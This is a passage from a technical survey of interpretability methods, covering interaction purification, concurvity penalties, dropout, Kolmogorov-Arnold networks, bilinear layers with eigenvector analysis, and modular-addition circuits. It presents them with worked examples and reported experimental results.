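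In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) turned the rule into a procedure for models built from decision trees. The procedure works on a table of the pairwise term's values. Suppose a model stores all four prices in that table and has no main effects.

1. The average is 300 for new houses and 300 for old ones. The procedure moves these averages into the main effect of age, which leaves −100 and +100 for new houses and −150 and +150 for old ones.
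2. The remaining averages are −125 for small houses and +125 for large ones. These move into the main effect of size and leave ±25 in the table.
3. The main effect of age is now 300 everywhere, so it moves into the constant.

The procedure never changes the model's predictions. One pass is enough when the weights are equal. Otherwise, the procedure repeats the first two steps, and Lengerich and colleagues proved that it converges quickly to the unique answer.

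That answer depends on the weights. Old age lowers the price of a small house by 50 and raises that of a large one by 50. In a town where 90 per cent of both new and old houses are small, the main effect of age is 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 50 = −40. In a town where 90 per cent of both are large, it is +40. The main effect therefore has opposite signs in the two towns, although the model and its predictions are the same.

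On real data, purification changed what people would conclude from the models. In a tree model of California house prices, the original heat map for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact, which came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. In a model of intensive-care deaths, the curve for blood urea nitrogen changed noticeably, although training had fitted main effects before interactions to prevent such leakage. Some purified curves were also more jagged, because the heat maps had masked noise.

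Tasks with known answers need the same care. An earlier study had generated artificial genetic data from several formulas and concluded that random forests, a kind of tree model, were poor at learning interactions. Lengerich and colleagues purified the formulas and found that the interactions were equally strong in every formula that had one, but the main effects were three times as strong in one formula as in another. The forests had learned the interactions more readily when the main effects were strong, a less pessimistic result than the earlier study's.

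Whether two inputs interact can depend on g. If a large house always costs twice as much as a small one of the same age, age and size interact in their effect on the price but not on its logarithm, because doubling the price adds a constant to the logarithm.

### When correlated inputs trade off

Purification rewrites a single function, so it cannot choose between functions that agree on the data but differ elsewhere. For example, in the town where size and age add up to 150, the functions 2 × size and 300 − 2 × age agree on the data, and neither has an interaction to purify. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem under its statistical name, *concurvity*. Concurvity means that some combination of the curves adds up to zero on the data, so training can add that combination to any solution without changing the fit.

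Their remedy is to penalise the absolute correlation between the outputs of each pair of curves, averaged over all pairs. In the town example, this rules out size + (150 − age), because its two parts rise and fall together. The penalty doesn't distinguish size alone from age alone, because each leaves the other input's curve flat, and a flat curve is uncorrelated with everything. The three-factor weight decay described earlier doesn't distinguish them either.

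Siems and colleagues observed this tie in neural additive models trained on a task where the outcome equalled the first of two inputs. When the inputs were independent, the models found the right curves with or without the penalty. When the inputs were identical, the unpenalised models used both, while the penalised models used one or the other, with no preference for the correct one. When the correlation was 0.9, the penalised models were more likely to select the correct input. The penalty makes a model assign an effect to one input, but the model can favour the correct input only if the two differ in the data.

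On California Housing, the penalty cut the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the typical test error by about 10 per cent. The curves for population and number of households, which were large and mostly cancelled out without the penalty, became nearly flat. Across 60 training runs, the importance of most inputs varied less than it did without the penalty, but for correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude, each input's importance fell into two clusters, depending on which of the two training had selected. Someone who trained the model once would see a clean division of the effect and no sign that another run could divide it differently.

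Siems and colleagues also compared their penalty with a restricted structure. NeuralProphet, a forecasting program, can model a series as a daily pattern plus a weekly one, each a sum of waves. By default, the daily pattern has waves of one to six cycles a day and the weekly pattern has waves of one to three cycles a week, so they share no frequency. On artificial data, these defaults separated the two patterns but fitted poorly. With 400 waves in each pattern, the fit was almost exact, but the weekly pattern now included a wave of seven cycles a week, which is the same as one cycle a day. The two patterns also contained large waves that cancelled each other out. Adding the penalty to the larger model separated the patterns and kept most of the accuracy.

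The penalty worked better than the structural restriction here, but the restriction was cruder than it needed to be. Leaving out only the weekly waves that complete a multiple of seven cycles per week would have removed exactly the overlap, and the daily part could still have supplied those waves. Siems and colleagues did not test this. It requires knowing where the overlap lies, which is easy for waves but hard for population and households.

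### Ordinary networks mix separate interactions

A penalty that makes weights sparse may not be enough to keep unrelated interactions apart in an unrestricted network. Tsang and colleagues tested this with the function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, whose correct parts are the two products. They trained ten networks with four hidden layers of 100 units, using an L1 penalty, weight decay or neither. A hidden unit counted as entangled if weights above a chosen threshold connected it to inputs from both products. With either penalty, the first layer mostly kept the products apart, but in the second layer nearly every unit that contributed to either product was entangled, whatever the threshold.

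The measure is based only on connections, not on what each unit computes with them. A network could pass both products through the same units and still output their exact sum. Di Cecco's Q would show no interaction between the two pairs in such a network, although someone studying its units would find the pairs hard to separate. An additive function therefore need not be computed in separate parts of the network, and only a structural constraint on the connections guarantees that separation.

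Tsang and colleagues' own design combines structure with a penalty. One input layer feeds several blocks that never exchange information, and the model adds the blocks' outputs. The blocks alone would not help, because each could still use all four inputs. A gate for every combination of input and block therefore controls which inputs a block receives. If kᵢ is the number of inputs that reach block i, the penalty is

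max(largest kᵢ − K, 0) + λ × (average kᵢ over the blocks in use).

The first term discourages blocks with more than K inputs and the second favours small blocks. Once the largest block has settled at K inputs or fewer, training continues without the penalty and with the gates fixed, so the architecture enforces the structure learned under the penalty. On x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, this method separated the two products completely and predicted about as accurately as the ordinary network.

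On California Housing, limiting each block to two inputs gave an error of 0.448, against 0.445 for the ordinary network. On bicycle rentals, each block needed four inputs to come close to the ordinary network's error, which is too many to plot the block's function as a heat map. Tsang and colleagues also tried removing the blocks and applying the penalty to every layer. This version was just as accurate on the housing data, with at most three inputs interacting. That suggests the penalty was responsible for much of the result, but they do not report whether this version recovers the right parts on a task where those parts are known. They also caution that neither version is guaranteed to find the correct interactions.

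Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, needed even more help from regularisation. Their model starts from a linear formula and lets a network adjust each coefficient:

prediction = β₀ + Σ xⱼβⱼ(1 + gⱼ(the other inputs)).

The network for input j never receives xⱼ, and its output is zero when the other inputs are at their averages. This structure guarantees that βⱼ is the effect of xⱼ when everything else is average. It does not limit which interactions the networks learn, so Xu and colleagues penalise the weights attached to each input as a group. They also add noise after the first layer, because later layers could otherwise amplify the weakened signals. On a small artificial example with three inputs, networks trained with both the penalty and the noise correctly did not use the input that played no part in the interactions.

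### How dropout weakens interactions

Dropout discourages interactions without a structural limit on which inputs may interact. All k inputs that an effect needs remain with probability (1 − p)^k when dropout sets each input to zero with probability p. If the effect is the product of those inputs, its average shrinks by that factor. Lengerich and colleagues showed that general interactions shrink by the same factor, apart from an extra term for what remains of the effect when some of its inputs are zero. The gradients that train the network also shrink by this factor, so at p = 0.5 a two-input effect receives a quarter of its normal training signal and a four-input effect a sixteenth.

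The same factor, (1 − p)^k, can persist in the finished network. During training, dropout software usually divides the surviving inputs by 1 − p to keep their average size unchanged. A network that computes c × x₁x₂…x_k can then fit the training data only if c = (1 − p)^k, which cancels the enlargement. After training, the software stops enlarging the inputs, so the network predicts only (1 − p)^k of the true effect.

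This decay only partly offsets the growth in the number of possible interactions, although Lengerich and colleagues argue that the two balance. 25 inputs form 300 pairs and 12,650 groups of four. Multiplying these counts by their survival probabilities under dropout at p = 0.5 gives 75 and 791, and the product keeps rising up to groups of eight.

The best dropout rate depends on which interactions are real. Lengerich and colleagues added k random numbers to each document in a text-classification dataset and created a new category, which was the correct label when all k numbers exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one added number to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. For New York bicycle rentals, where the hour and the day of the week matter jointly, the best rate was zero. Weight decay was a poor alternative on pure noise because the networks predicted a constant when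 its strength exceeded 0.2.

They also suggest that image networks usually need less dropout because a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels, which allows far fewer interactions. The network's structure would then be reducing the regularisation it needs, but they offer this as an explanation of common practice and did not test it.

### Making additivity adjustable

Dropout inside a network counts interacting hidden units and not interacting inputs, so its effect on the final function is hard to predict. Di Cecco's quadrilateral loss measures that function directly. For many inputs, it takes two data points x and x̃, exchanges their i-th inputs to get x′ and x̃′, and calculates

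Qᵢ = F(x) − F(x′) − F(x̃′) + F(x̃).

This tests input i against all the others at once. It also detects interactions that second derivatives miss. The function max(0, x₁ + x₂), a typical hidden unit, consists of two linear pieces, so its mixed derivative is zero everywhere except where x₁ + x₂ = 0. With x = (1, 1) and x̃ = (−1, −1), Q is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, so the test detects the interaction.

Di Cecco varied the penalty's strength on a network with one hidden layer and California Housing data.

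| λ | Test error | Average Q² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.855 |
| 0.1 | 0.378 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.423 | 0.001 |

At still larger penalty strengths, the error reached 0.470, while Q² levelled off near 0.0001, the noise level of its estimate. Di Cecco puts the error of fully additive models of this size at about 0.44. A very strong penalty therefore seems to reduce accuracy more than banning interactions outright, and it still doesn't guarantee that the model has none.

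A reader needs curves that hold whatever the values of the other inputs. On California Housing, the plots for latitude and longitude kept changing shape until λ reached about 10. Di Cecco emphasises that the first 91 per cent of the interaction disappears with little loss of accuracy, but this reduction, at a λ of 0.1, does not make those two plots safe to read. The plots for income and house age barely changed at any λ, because their effects were already close to additive.

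The size of an input's interactions early in training is a poor guide to how much remains under the penalty. Latitude and longitude had the largest interactions early on, and the penalty reduced them more than a thousandfold. Average occupancy had the smallest, which fell only sixfold. Over 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between an input's early and final interaction averaged 0.25. A designer who picks pairwise terms by their size in an unpenalised network may therefore pick the wrong ones.

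Additivity can improve accuracy on small datasets, whether a penalty or the architecture produces it. On 303 heart-disease patients, the unrestricted network had a prediction loss of 0.642, the penalised network 0.354 and the neural additive model 0.355. The unrestricted network had learned interactions that were mostly noise, and either method removed them. In Di Cecco's figures for three medical datasets, every additive method beat the unrestricted network except the trees on diabetes progression, which had an error of 0.332 against the network's 0.320. Di Cecco nevertheless says that every additive method did better on all three.

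Di Cecco also turned a penalised network into an exactly additive one by assigning each hidden unit to a single input, deleting the other connections and retraining. The retrained network's error was 0.395, against 0.388 for a network that was additive from the start. When the designer already knew which structure to impose, finding it through a penalty did not improve accuracy.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

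A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, extends the additive form to several layers. Each connection applies a learned curve of one variable, and each unit adds up the results it receives. Di Cecco notes that a KAN with one layer is exactly a generalised additive model if no further function is applied to the sums. A KAN with two layers can also represent interactions, but every part is still a curve that a person can plot.

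Those curves are not unique. A two-layer KAN can compute the product xy as (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, using two hidden units and six curves. For positive inputs it can also use exp(log x + log y), which needs only one hidden unit and three curves, though nothing in the architecture favours this smaller version. Both networks give the same outputs on positive inputs, but a reader would see straight lines and parabolas in the first, and logarithms and an exponential in the second.

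Liu and colleagues, who introduced KANs in 2024, therefore relied on regularisation to make them readable. They used a version of the L1 penalty that penalises the average size of each curve's output. They found this insufficient by itself, so they added an entropy penalty, which favours a few strong curves over many weak ones. After training, they deleted the units whose remaining connections were weak. In one example, this reduced a network with five hidden units to the single unit that the generating formula, exp(sin(πx) + y²), requires. The architecture allowed each curve to be plotted, while the penalties and pruning left few enough curves to compare with the formula.

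## Bilinear layers: products of two linear maps

An additive model with pairwise terms needs a heat map for every pair of inputs, which becomes impractical for an image with hundreds of pixels. A bilinear layer also restricts interactions to pairs, but each term is a fixed multiple of the product xᵢxⱼ, so a single number replaces each heat map. The layer computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where W and V are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of g(x) is the output of one hidden unit, which multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. A third matrix, P, combines the hidden units into the layer's outputs.

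*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposes bilinear layers as a more interpretable replacement for the standard layers in language models. It cites earlier experiments by Shazeer in which bilinear layers performed at least as well as standard ones in a model of about 120 million parameters. Sharkey argues that in a bilinear layer, the joint effect of two inputs does not depend on the other inputs, so a person can study each pair separately and add up the results. In a standard layer, by contrast, the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ on a hidden unit such as max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃) depends on x₃.

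### From weights to eigenvectors

To analyse a bilinear layer, a person first chooses an output direction u to explain, such as the score an image classifier gives to the digit 5. Suppose hidden unit k has input weights wₖ and vₖ and sends its result along the vector pₖ. The output along u is then

Σₖ (u·pₖ)(wₖ·x)(vₖ·x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₖ (u·pₖ) wₖvₖᵀ.

Q is the *interaction matrix* for u, and its entry in row i and column j multiplies xᵢxⱼ. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number, replacing Q with the average of Q and its transpose does not change the output. The averaged matrix is symmetric, and every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches or flips. If eᵢ is an eigenvector of length 1 and its stretching factor, or eigenvalue, is λᵢ, the output is

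λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

The products between different inputs have disappeared. Each eigenvector contributes separately, and the size of its eigenvalue measures its importance.

Take a layer with two inputs and two hidden units, which compute x₁ × (x₁ + 4x₂) and x₂ × x₂. Their sum is x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂², and Q has the rows (1, 4) and (0, 1). Averaging Q with its transpose gives the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). This matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so its eigenvalues are 3 and −1, and the output is

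3(x₁ + x₂)²/2 − (x₁ − x₂)²/2.

The output is therefore high when the inputs are large and have the same sign, and negative when they are equal in size but opposite in sign, a pattern that was hard to see from the hidden units.

Other hidden units can compute the same function. The table lists four versions and the smallest possible weight decay penalty on W, V and P for each. For a hidden unit of strength σ, the smallest penalty is 3σ^(2/3).

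| Hidden units | Weight-decay penalty |
|---|---|
| x₁ × (x₁ + 4x₂) and x₂ × x₂ | 10.7 |
| (x₁ + x₂) × (x₁ + x₂) and 2x₁ × x₂ | 9.5 |
| One squared term for each eigenvector | 9.2 |
| (x₁ + 3.73x₂) × (x₁ + 0.27x₂) | 7.6 |

All four give the same symmetric matrix. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain that this holds in general because two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised weights agree. The function therefore determines the interaction matrix but not the hidden units. Weight decay favours the version with a single hidden unit. That unit corresponds to two eigenvectors, one with a positive eigenvalue and one with a negative eigenvalue, so having few hidden units is not quite the same as having few eigenvectors.

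### What the form leaves open

The architecture guarantees that every output is a sum of pairwise products of inputs, with coefficients that anyone can calculate from the weights, but the sum can have many terms. A layer with as many hidden units as inputs can compute any sum of pairwise products for a single output by using one unit for each eigenvector. An image with 784 pixels has 307,720 pairwise products, counting squares. In the terms used earlier, the layer has decomposable form, but training still has to produce a decomposable solution.

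Eigenvectors can also misrepresent parts that are not perpendicular. If the true rule is x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)², the correct parts are x₁ and x₁ + x₂, but the eigenvectors are roughly 0.85x₁ + 0.53x₂ and 0.53x₁ − 0.85x₂. The first lies between the two correct directions, and the second resembles neither. If two eigenvalues are equal, as for x₁² + x₂², any pair of perpendicular directions can serve as the eigenvectors. The eigenvectors also depend on the units of measurement. In the example with eigenvalues 3 and −1, using a unit half as large for x₂ changes the leading eigenvector from x₁ + x₂ to about x₁ + 1.4x₂ in the original units.

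Sharkey left the choice of parts open and called it somewhat arbitrary. In a footnote, he suggested making the layers easier to interpret by adding an L1 penalty on the output of one of the two linear maps, or by limiting that map's rank. So his original proposal already suggested combining the bilinear structure with regularisation or a tighter constraint, though he tested neither.

### Handwritten digits with and without noise

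In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) trained bilinear classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. In their network, a linear map turns the 784 pixels into 512 numbers, a bilinear layer with 512 hidden units processes these, and a second linear map produces a score for each digit. They computed the eigenvectors for each digit's score and converted them back into images.

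Without noise in training, the leading eigenvectors concentrated on outlying pixels instead of the digit's strokes. Pixels near the border are blank in almost every image, so a few unusual images can determine their weights. When Pearce and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images, the eigenvectors put less weight on these pixels and came to look like digits or parts of digits. For the digit 5, two of the leading eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke in different positions and the next two matched the bottom curve.

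They trained five models with noise increasing from none to a norm of 1, about three times the norm of an average digit. The test accuracies were 97.6, 98.1, 98.1, 97.8 and 97.2 per cent. Moderate noise improved both accuracy and readability, and even the strongest noise lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points compared with no noise. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would have had little reason to pick the most heavily regularised model, despite its readable eigenvectors.

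Pearce and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. In the main text, they write that more noise produces a lower-rank spectrum, meaning that fewer eigenvalues are far from zero. In the appendix that measures this, they report that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduces it. They calculate this number by squaring the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values and dividing by the sum of the eigenvalues' squares. The result is k when k eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero, and 1.6 for the eigenvalues 3 and −1.

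A short calculation supports the appendix. If independent noise of variance σ² reaches each input of a bilinear layer, the output xᵀQx varies with variance

4σ²‖Qx‖² + 2σ⁴(λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Training with a squared error has to keep this variance small. Its first term is the penalty on squared slopes from earlier. The eigenvalues enter both terms as squares, so training with noise favours spreading an effect over many of them, as it did with the eight copies of an input. The same expression explains why the border pixels fade. Without noise, if a pixel is blank in every training image, its row of Q doesn't affect the training error. Noise makes the pixel vary, so its row adds to ‖Qx‖². The calculation is only a guide, because these classifiers minimise a different error.

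Weight decay removed the long tail of small eigenvalues but hardly changed the leading eigenvectors. The earlier mathematics predicted that a bilinear layer with weight decay would have fewer and better-defined parts. This experiment supports the prediction of fewer parts, though it measured eigenvectors rather than the hidden units that the mathematics describes. Pearce and colleagues also used AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss, so the theorem does not apply exactly.

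Other kinds of regularisation helped less than Gaussian noise. Dropout had little effect, and the models still overfitted at rates above 0.5. Adding noise to the networks' internal values had no measurable effect, perhaps because the networks were so shallow. Blackening or whitening random pixels gave lower accuracy and less readable eigenvectors than Gaussian noise, and smooth patches of noise did not remove the overfitting at all. Shifting, rotating or blurring the training images made the eigenvectors smoother, but without noise they still responded to pixels near the edges. Large shifts also split a single pattern into several eigenvectors at different positions.

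In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) reported that adding noise between layers removed the large weights at the edges and raised accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 per cent. However, they also added noise to the images, and the improvement may have come entirely from that, so the result is compatible with the later finding that internal noise alone does nothing. They also found that weight decay removed fine speckle from the eigenvectors, a somewhat larger effect than in the later paper. Accuracy was the same with both kinds of regularisation as with neither. They suggest that regularisation selects the more interpretable weights from many settings that perform equally well.

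This is strong evidence against the claim that a bilinear structure makes regularisation unnecessary, at least for these images. The structure lets a person extract the parts, but noise largely determines whether those parts look like digits. The experiments don't show how much the structure improves the solution, because Pearce and colleagues did not measure the parts of an ordinary network with and without noise. A standard layer doesn't have these eigenvectors, so that comparison would need another measure. The network trained without noise may also have had some regularisation, since their default settings include weight decay.

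### Do the eigenvectors recur, and do they matter?

Pearce and colleagues trained five networks at each of several sizes and compared their eigenvectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The leading eigenvectors had similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. Similarity tended to be higher between larger networks, and it fell for less important eigenvectors. In the workshop experiments, keeping only ten eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

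Part of this agreement may be due to regularisation. The standard settings for these networks included noise and weight decay, and Pearce and colleagues do not report the comparison without them. The data must also contribute, because all the networks learned from the same images. The result shows that a regularised bilinear network can have few, recurring parts, but not that the architecture makes them recur.

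Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to attack the classifiers. To make a network mistake other digits for a 3, for instance, an attacker can add a pattern that activates one eigenvector for 3 without activating others. They calculated such a pattern from the ten leading positive eigenvectors using a matrix operation, the pseudoinverse. This required only the weights, so they didn't have to run the network.

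One attack on a network trained without noise restricted the pattern to pixels at the outer edge that are active in fewer than 1 per cent of images. The pattern still caused more errors than a random rearrangement of it, and it made the network mistake more images for the chosen digit. The large edge weights were therefore a real weakness of the network and not a by-product of how the researchers drew the eigenvectors. An attack using the whole image also worked on a network trained with noise, so more readable eigenvectors did not make the classifier secure.

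### Recovering a hidden labelling rule

Pearce and colleagues also used a known-answer task from a public interpretability challenge. Each MNIST image is labelled "true" if it closely resembles either a hidden target image (a particular handwritten 1) or the target's negative, with black and white swapped, and "false" otherwise.

They trained a bilinear network on this rule and analysed the difference between its scores for "true" and "false". One eigenvector had an eigenvalue of 0.19, and all others had eigenvalues of 0.04 or less in magnitude. That eigenvector matched the target image and was enough to perform the task. Its contribution is a square, so it is high for images that resemble either the target or its negative.

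Two of the remaining eigenvectors sharpened the boundary between "true" and "false" in ways that fitted quirks of the training images. Stronger regularisation removed these extra eigenvectors, but the network had found the correct part without it. Someone who did not know the answer could probably have guessed it from the gap between 0.19 and 0.04, but on a harder task the extra parts might not be so small.

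The task also suits the method unusually well, because a single squared term measures almost exactly how much an input resembles an image or its negative. The correct answer is therefore one eigenvector. A rule with two overlapping target images would be a harder test, because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and could mix the two images, as in x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)².

Even here, the basic bilinear form was not enough. The network has to compare the resemblance with a threshold, and a layer that only multiplies pairs of inputs has no constant to serve as one. Pearce and colleagues supplied it by adding constants to both factors:

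(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c).

With the constants b and c, the layer's formula expands into products of inputs, single inputs and a constant. Without b and c, the network approximated the threshold with further quadratic patterns, which did not carry over to new images. The researchers warn that training often fails to use these constants properly even when they are available. Other researchers had already worked out the rule inside the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear, but they needed several methods, the training data and a hint.

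### Circuits in language models

The outputs of a language model's middle layers have no obvious names like "digit 5". Pearce and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders to find features in the inputs and outputs of each bilinear layer, and rewrote the interaction matrix in terms of these features. Their main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories.

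One output feature becomes active after words such as "not" and "never" and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its interaction matrix shows how the layer computes it. Input features for negation interact strongly with input features for negative words, but neither kind interacts much with itself. The output feature therefore depends on both being present, and the layer changes a prediction of "bad" to "good" when the sentence contains "not".

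The eigenvalues fit this reading. As in the KAN example, a single product x₁x₂ is proportional to the difference between the squares of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and its matrix has eigenvalues ½ and −½. The squares cancel when only one input is nonzero, and only the positive term remains when the inputs are equal. The matrix for the negation feature had two dominant eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Using only the two corresponding eigenvectors, Pearce and colleagues predicted the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66, rising to 0.76 at large values. They say they chose this example because it was clear.

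A broader test covered three models with up to 335 million parameters. For most output features, two eigenvectors predicted how strongly the feature activated, with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where it was active. This suggests that many interactions in language models are simple, but the result depends on how long the sparse autoencoder trains. With 16 times as much training, the average correlation in one model rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. All three models used weight decay, and Pearce and colleagues report no comparison without it.

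Some interactions can be interpreted without sparse autoencoders. In a one-layer model from the workshop paper, 99 of the 100 largest weights linking one attention head to an opening quotation mark corresponded to a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "shout", followed by a comma or colon. Individual eigenvectors were harder to interpret. The leading positive eigenvector for "swim" responded both to phrases such as "love to" and to phrases about putting on clothes, because "swim" can also begin "swimsuit".

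The same problem appears in the digit models. An eigenvector's contribution is a square, so one eigenvector can respond to two opposite patterns. In the workshop paper, one eigenvector for the digit 1 contained 1s slanting in different directions. The images that most strongly activated another positive eigenvector for 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector probably cancelled this effect, so studying the positive eigenvector alone would be misleading. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that an eigenvector has a single meaning. They expect that requiring eigenvectors to be perpendicular will cause more trouble when many eigenvalues are large.

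Most deployed language models use gated layers rather than bilinear ones. Gated layers also multiply two linear maps, but they first apply a nonlinear activation function to one of them. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes this as a practical obstacle because it assumes that a bilinear version must be trained from scratch. But Pearce and colleagues converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually making the activation function linear during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for the same model with continued ordinary training. They did not examine whether the converted model's eigenvectors were readable. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) instead proposes an activation function designed to match the performance of current gated layers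 while keeping the readable weight structure.

### Stacking bilinear layers

A second bilinear layer multiplies outputs that are already products, so a two-layer network can contain interactions among four inputs. With L layers, an interaction can involve up to 2^L inputs. Interactions are therefore guaranteed to be pairwise only within each layer.

In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues extended their method to two layers by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first. With 300 dimensions, this gives 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit, and every further layer multiplies that by 300. But the second layer usually had only one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue per digit. For the digit 6, the positive branch contained sharp strokes typical of a 6, and the negative branch vague shapes resembling one. Pearce and colleagues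 suggest that this helps the network reject digits that merely look like a 6, but they did not test the idea.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each direction between two layers contributes to the final outputs through the whole network, then deleted the least important directions. This avoids listing every branch. They applied the method to a three-layer bilinear network trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Deleting about 70 per cent of the directions did not reduce accuracy, and deleting 90 per cent reduced it only slightly.

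When Dooms and colleagues decomposed each layer separately, the effective number of directions at each stage ranged from 83 to 229. Taking the whole network into account reduced the range to between 2 and 13. Most of the interactions in the first two bilinear layers were with a constant input, which makes them simple weighted sums, so the researchers could trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image, where they resembled digits.

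Dooms and colleagues trained the network with both noise and weight decay. Their table of settings lists a weight decay of 1.0, although they write in the text that noise was the only regularisation. Weight decay on products of matrices favours low rank, so it may account for some of the simplicity they found. They did not train a version without it. In their results, the bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks at every depth from one to four layers, although they claim equal accuracy in the abstract.

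Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues developed a way to check whether two deep bilinear networks compute the same function. It compares their symmetrised weights layer by layer, without writing out the enormous matrix for the whole network. The score is 1 only if the functions are equal up to a positive factor, and it covers all possible inputs, not just those in a test set. To test it, they trained a digit classifier to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on normal images did not reveal this hidden rule, but the weight-based score detected it and located it in the output for 9. They also followed a bilinear layer through training on modular addition, the task of the next section.

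The score can test whether separate training runs learn the same function, but not whether they compute it with the same parts. In a deep bilinear network, one layer can rotate its outputs and the next can reverse the rotation, leaving the function unchanged. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues designed the score to ignore such differences. Comparing the parts still requires a rule for choosing them, such as taking eigenvectors, and that rule introduces its own assumptions.

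## Modular arithmetic: a task with a known algorithm

Modular addition, which is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, is a known-answer task that gives researchers a specific algorithm to look for inside a trained network. Days of the week work this way with p = 7. If Sunday is day 0, then four days after Friday (day 5) is Tuesday (day 2), because 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores each of the p possible answers. Most experiments use a larger prime, such as 97 or 113, and train the network on some of the p² pairs and test it on the rest.

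### Numbers as angles

Suppose the numbers 0 to 6 sit at equal distances around a circle, so that the number a has the angle θₐ = 360° × a/7. Adding numbers modulo 7 then means adding their angles and ignoring full turns. The angles for 5 and 4 are about 257° and 206°. They add up to 463°, which is the same direction as 103°, the angle for 2.

A network can store each angle as a cosine and a sine and combine them with a standard identity:

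cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b.

For 5 and 4, this is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, the cosine of 103°. A similar identity gives the sine. The score for a candidate answer c is cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. Since θ_c is a constant, this score is a weighted sum of the cosine and sine of θₐ + θ_b, which the network has already computed.

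The numbers can also go around the circle k times if every angle is multiplied by k. This k is called the frequency, and p = 7 allows three different frequencies. The table shows each candidate's score by its distance from the right answer around the original circle.

| Frequency | Right answer | 1 away | 2 away | 3 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
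| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Average of all three | 1 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

Any one frequency is enough to give the right answer, but the closest wrong answer scores 0.62. The closest wrong answer differs between frequencies, so averaging them increases the right answer's lead. With p = 97, the lead is 0.002 for one frequency, 0.28 for an equal average of the five that were strongest in one trained network (6, 12, 21, 37 and 46), and 1.01 for the average of all 48.

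Nanda and colleagues (2023) found this method, the *Fourier algorithm*, by reverse-engineering a trained transformer.

### Sums, products and squares

A purely additive model, which scores each answer c by f_c(a) + g_c(b), cannot solve the task. For a fixed a, the right answer takes every value of c once as b varies, and likewise for a fixed b as a varies. The same is true of the answer that is one too high, so the two answers have equal total scores over all pairs. The right answer therefore cannot have the higher score on every pair.

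A bilinear layer, whose hidden units each multiply two weighted sums of the inputs, can carry out the key step exactly. The usual input has p entries for a and p for b, with a single 1 in each group marking the number. If the weights on the first group are the cosines of the p angles, the weighted sum is cos θₐ. The unit's second weighted sum gives cos θ_b in the same way, and the unit multiplies the two. Four units can compute the products for one frequency, so 20 units can implement five frequencies and 192 can implement all 48.

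Other units have to build the product indirectly. A unit that squares a sum computes

(cos θₐ + cos θ_b)² = 1 + cos(θₐ + θ_b) + cos(θₐ − θ_b) + ½cos 2θₐ + ½cos 2θ_b.

Only the cosine of the sum is useful, and other units must cancel the remaining terms. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) note in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that because of these extra terms, only two-fifths of the variation in such hidden units depends on a + b alone, even in an ideal network. By the same calculation, the share for a bilinear unit is one half, because cos θₐ cos θ_b contains equal amounts of cos(θₐ + θ_b) and cos(θₐ − θ_b). Standard units, which compute max(0, z), can approximate the square because max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2 and |z| has roughly the same shape as z².

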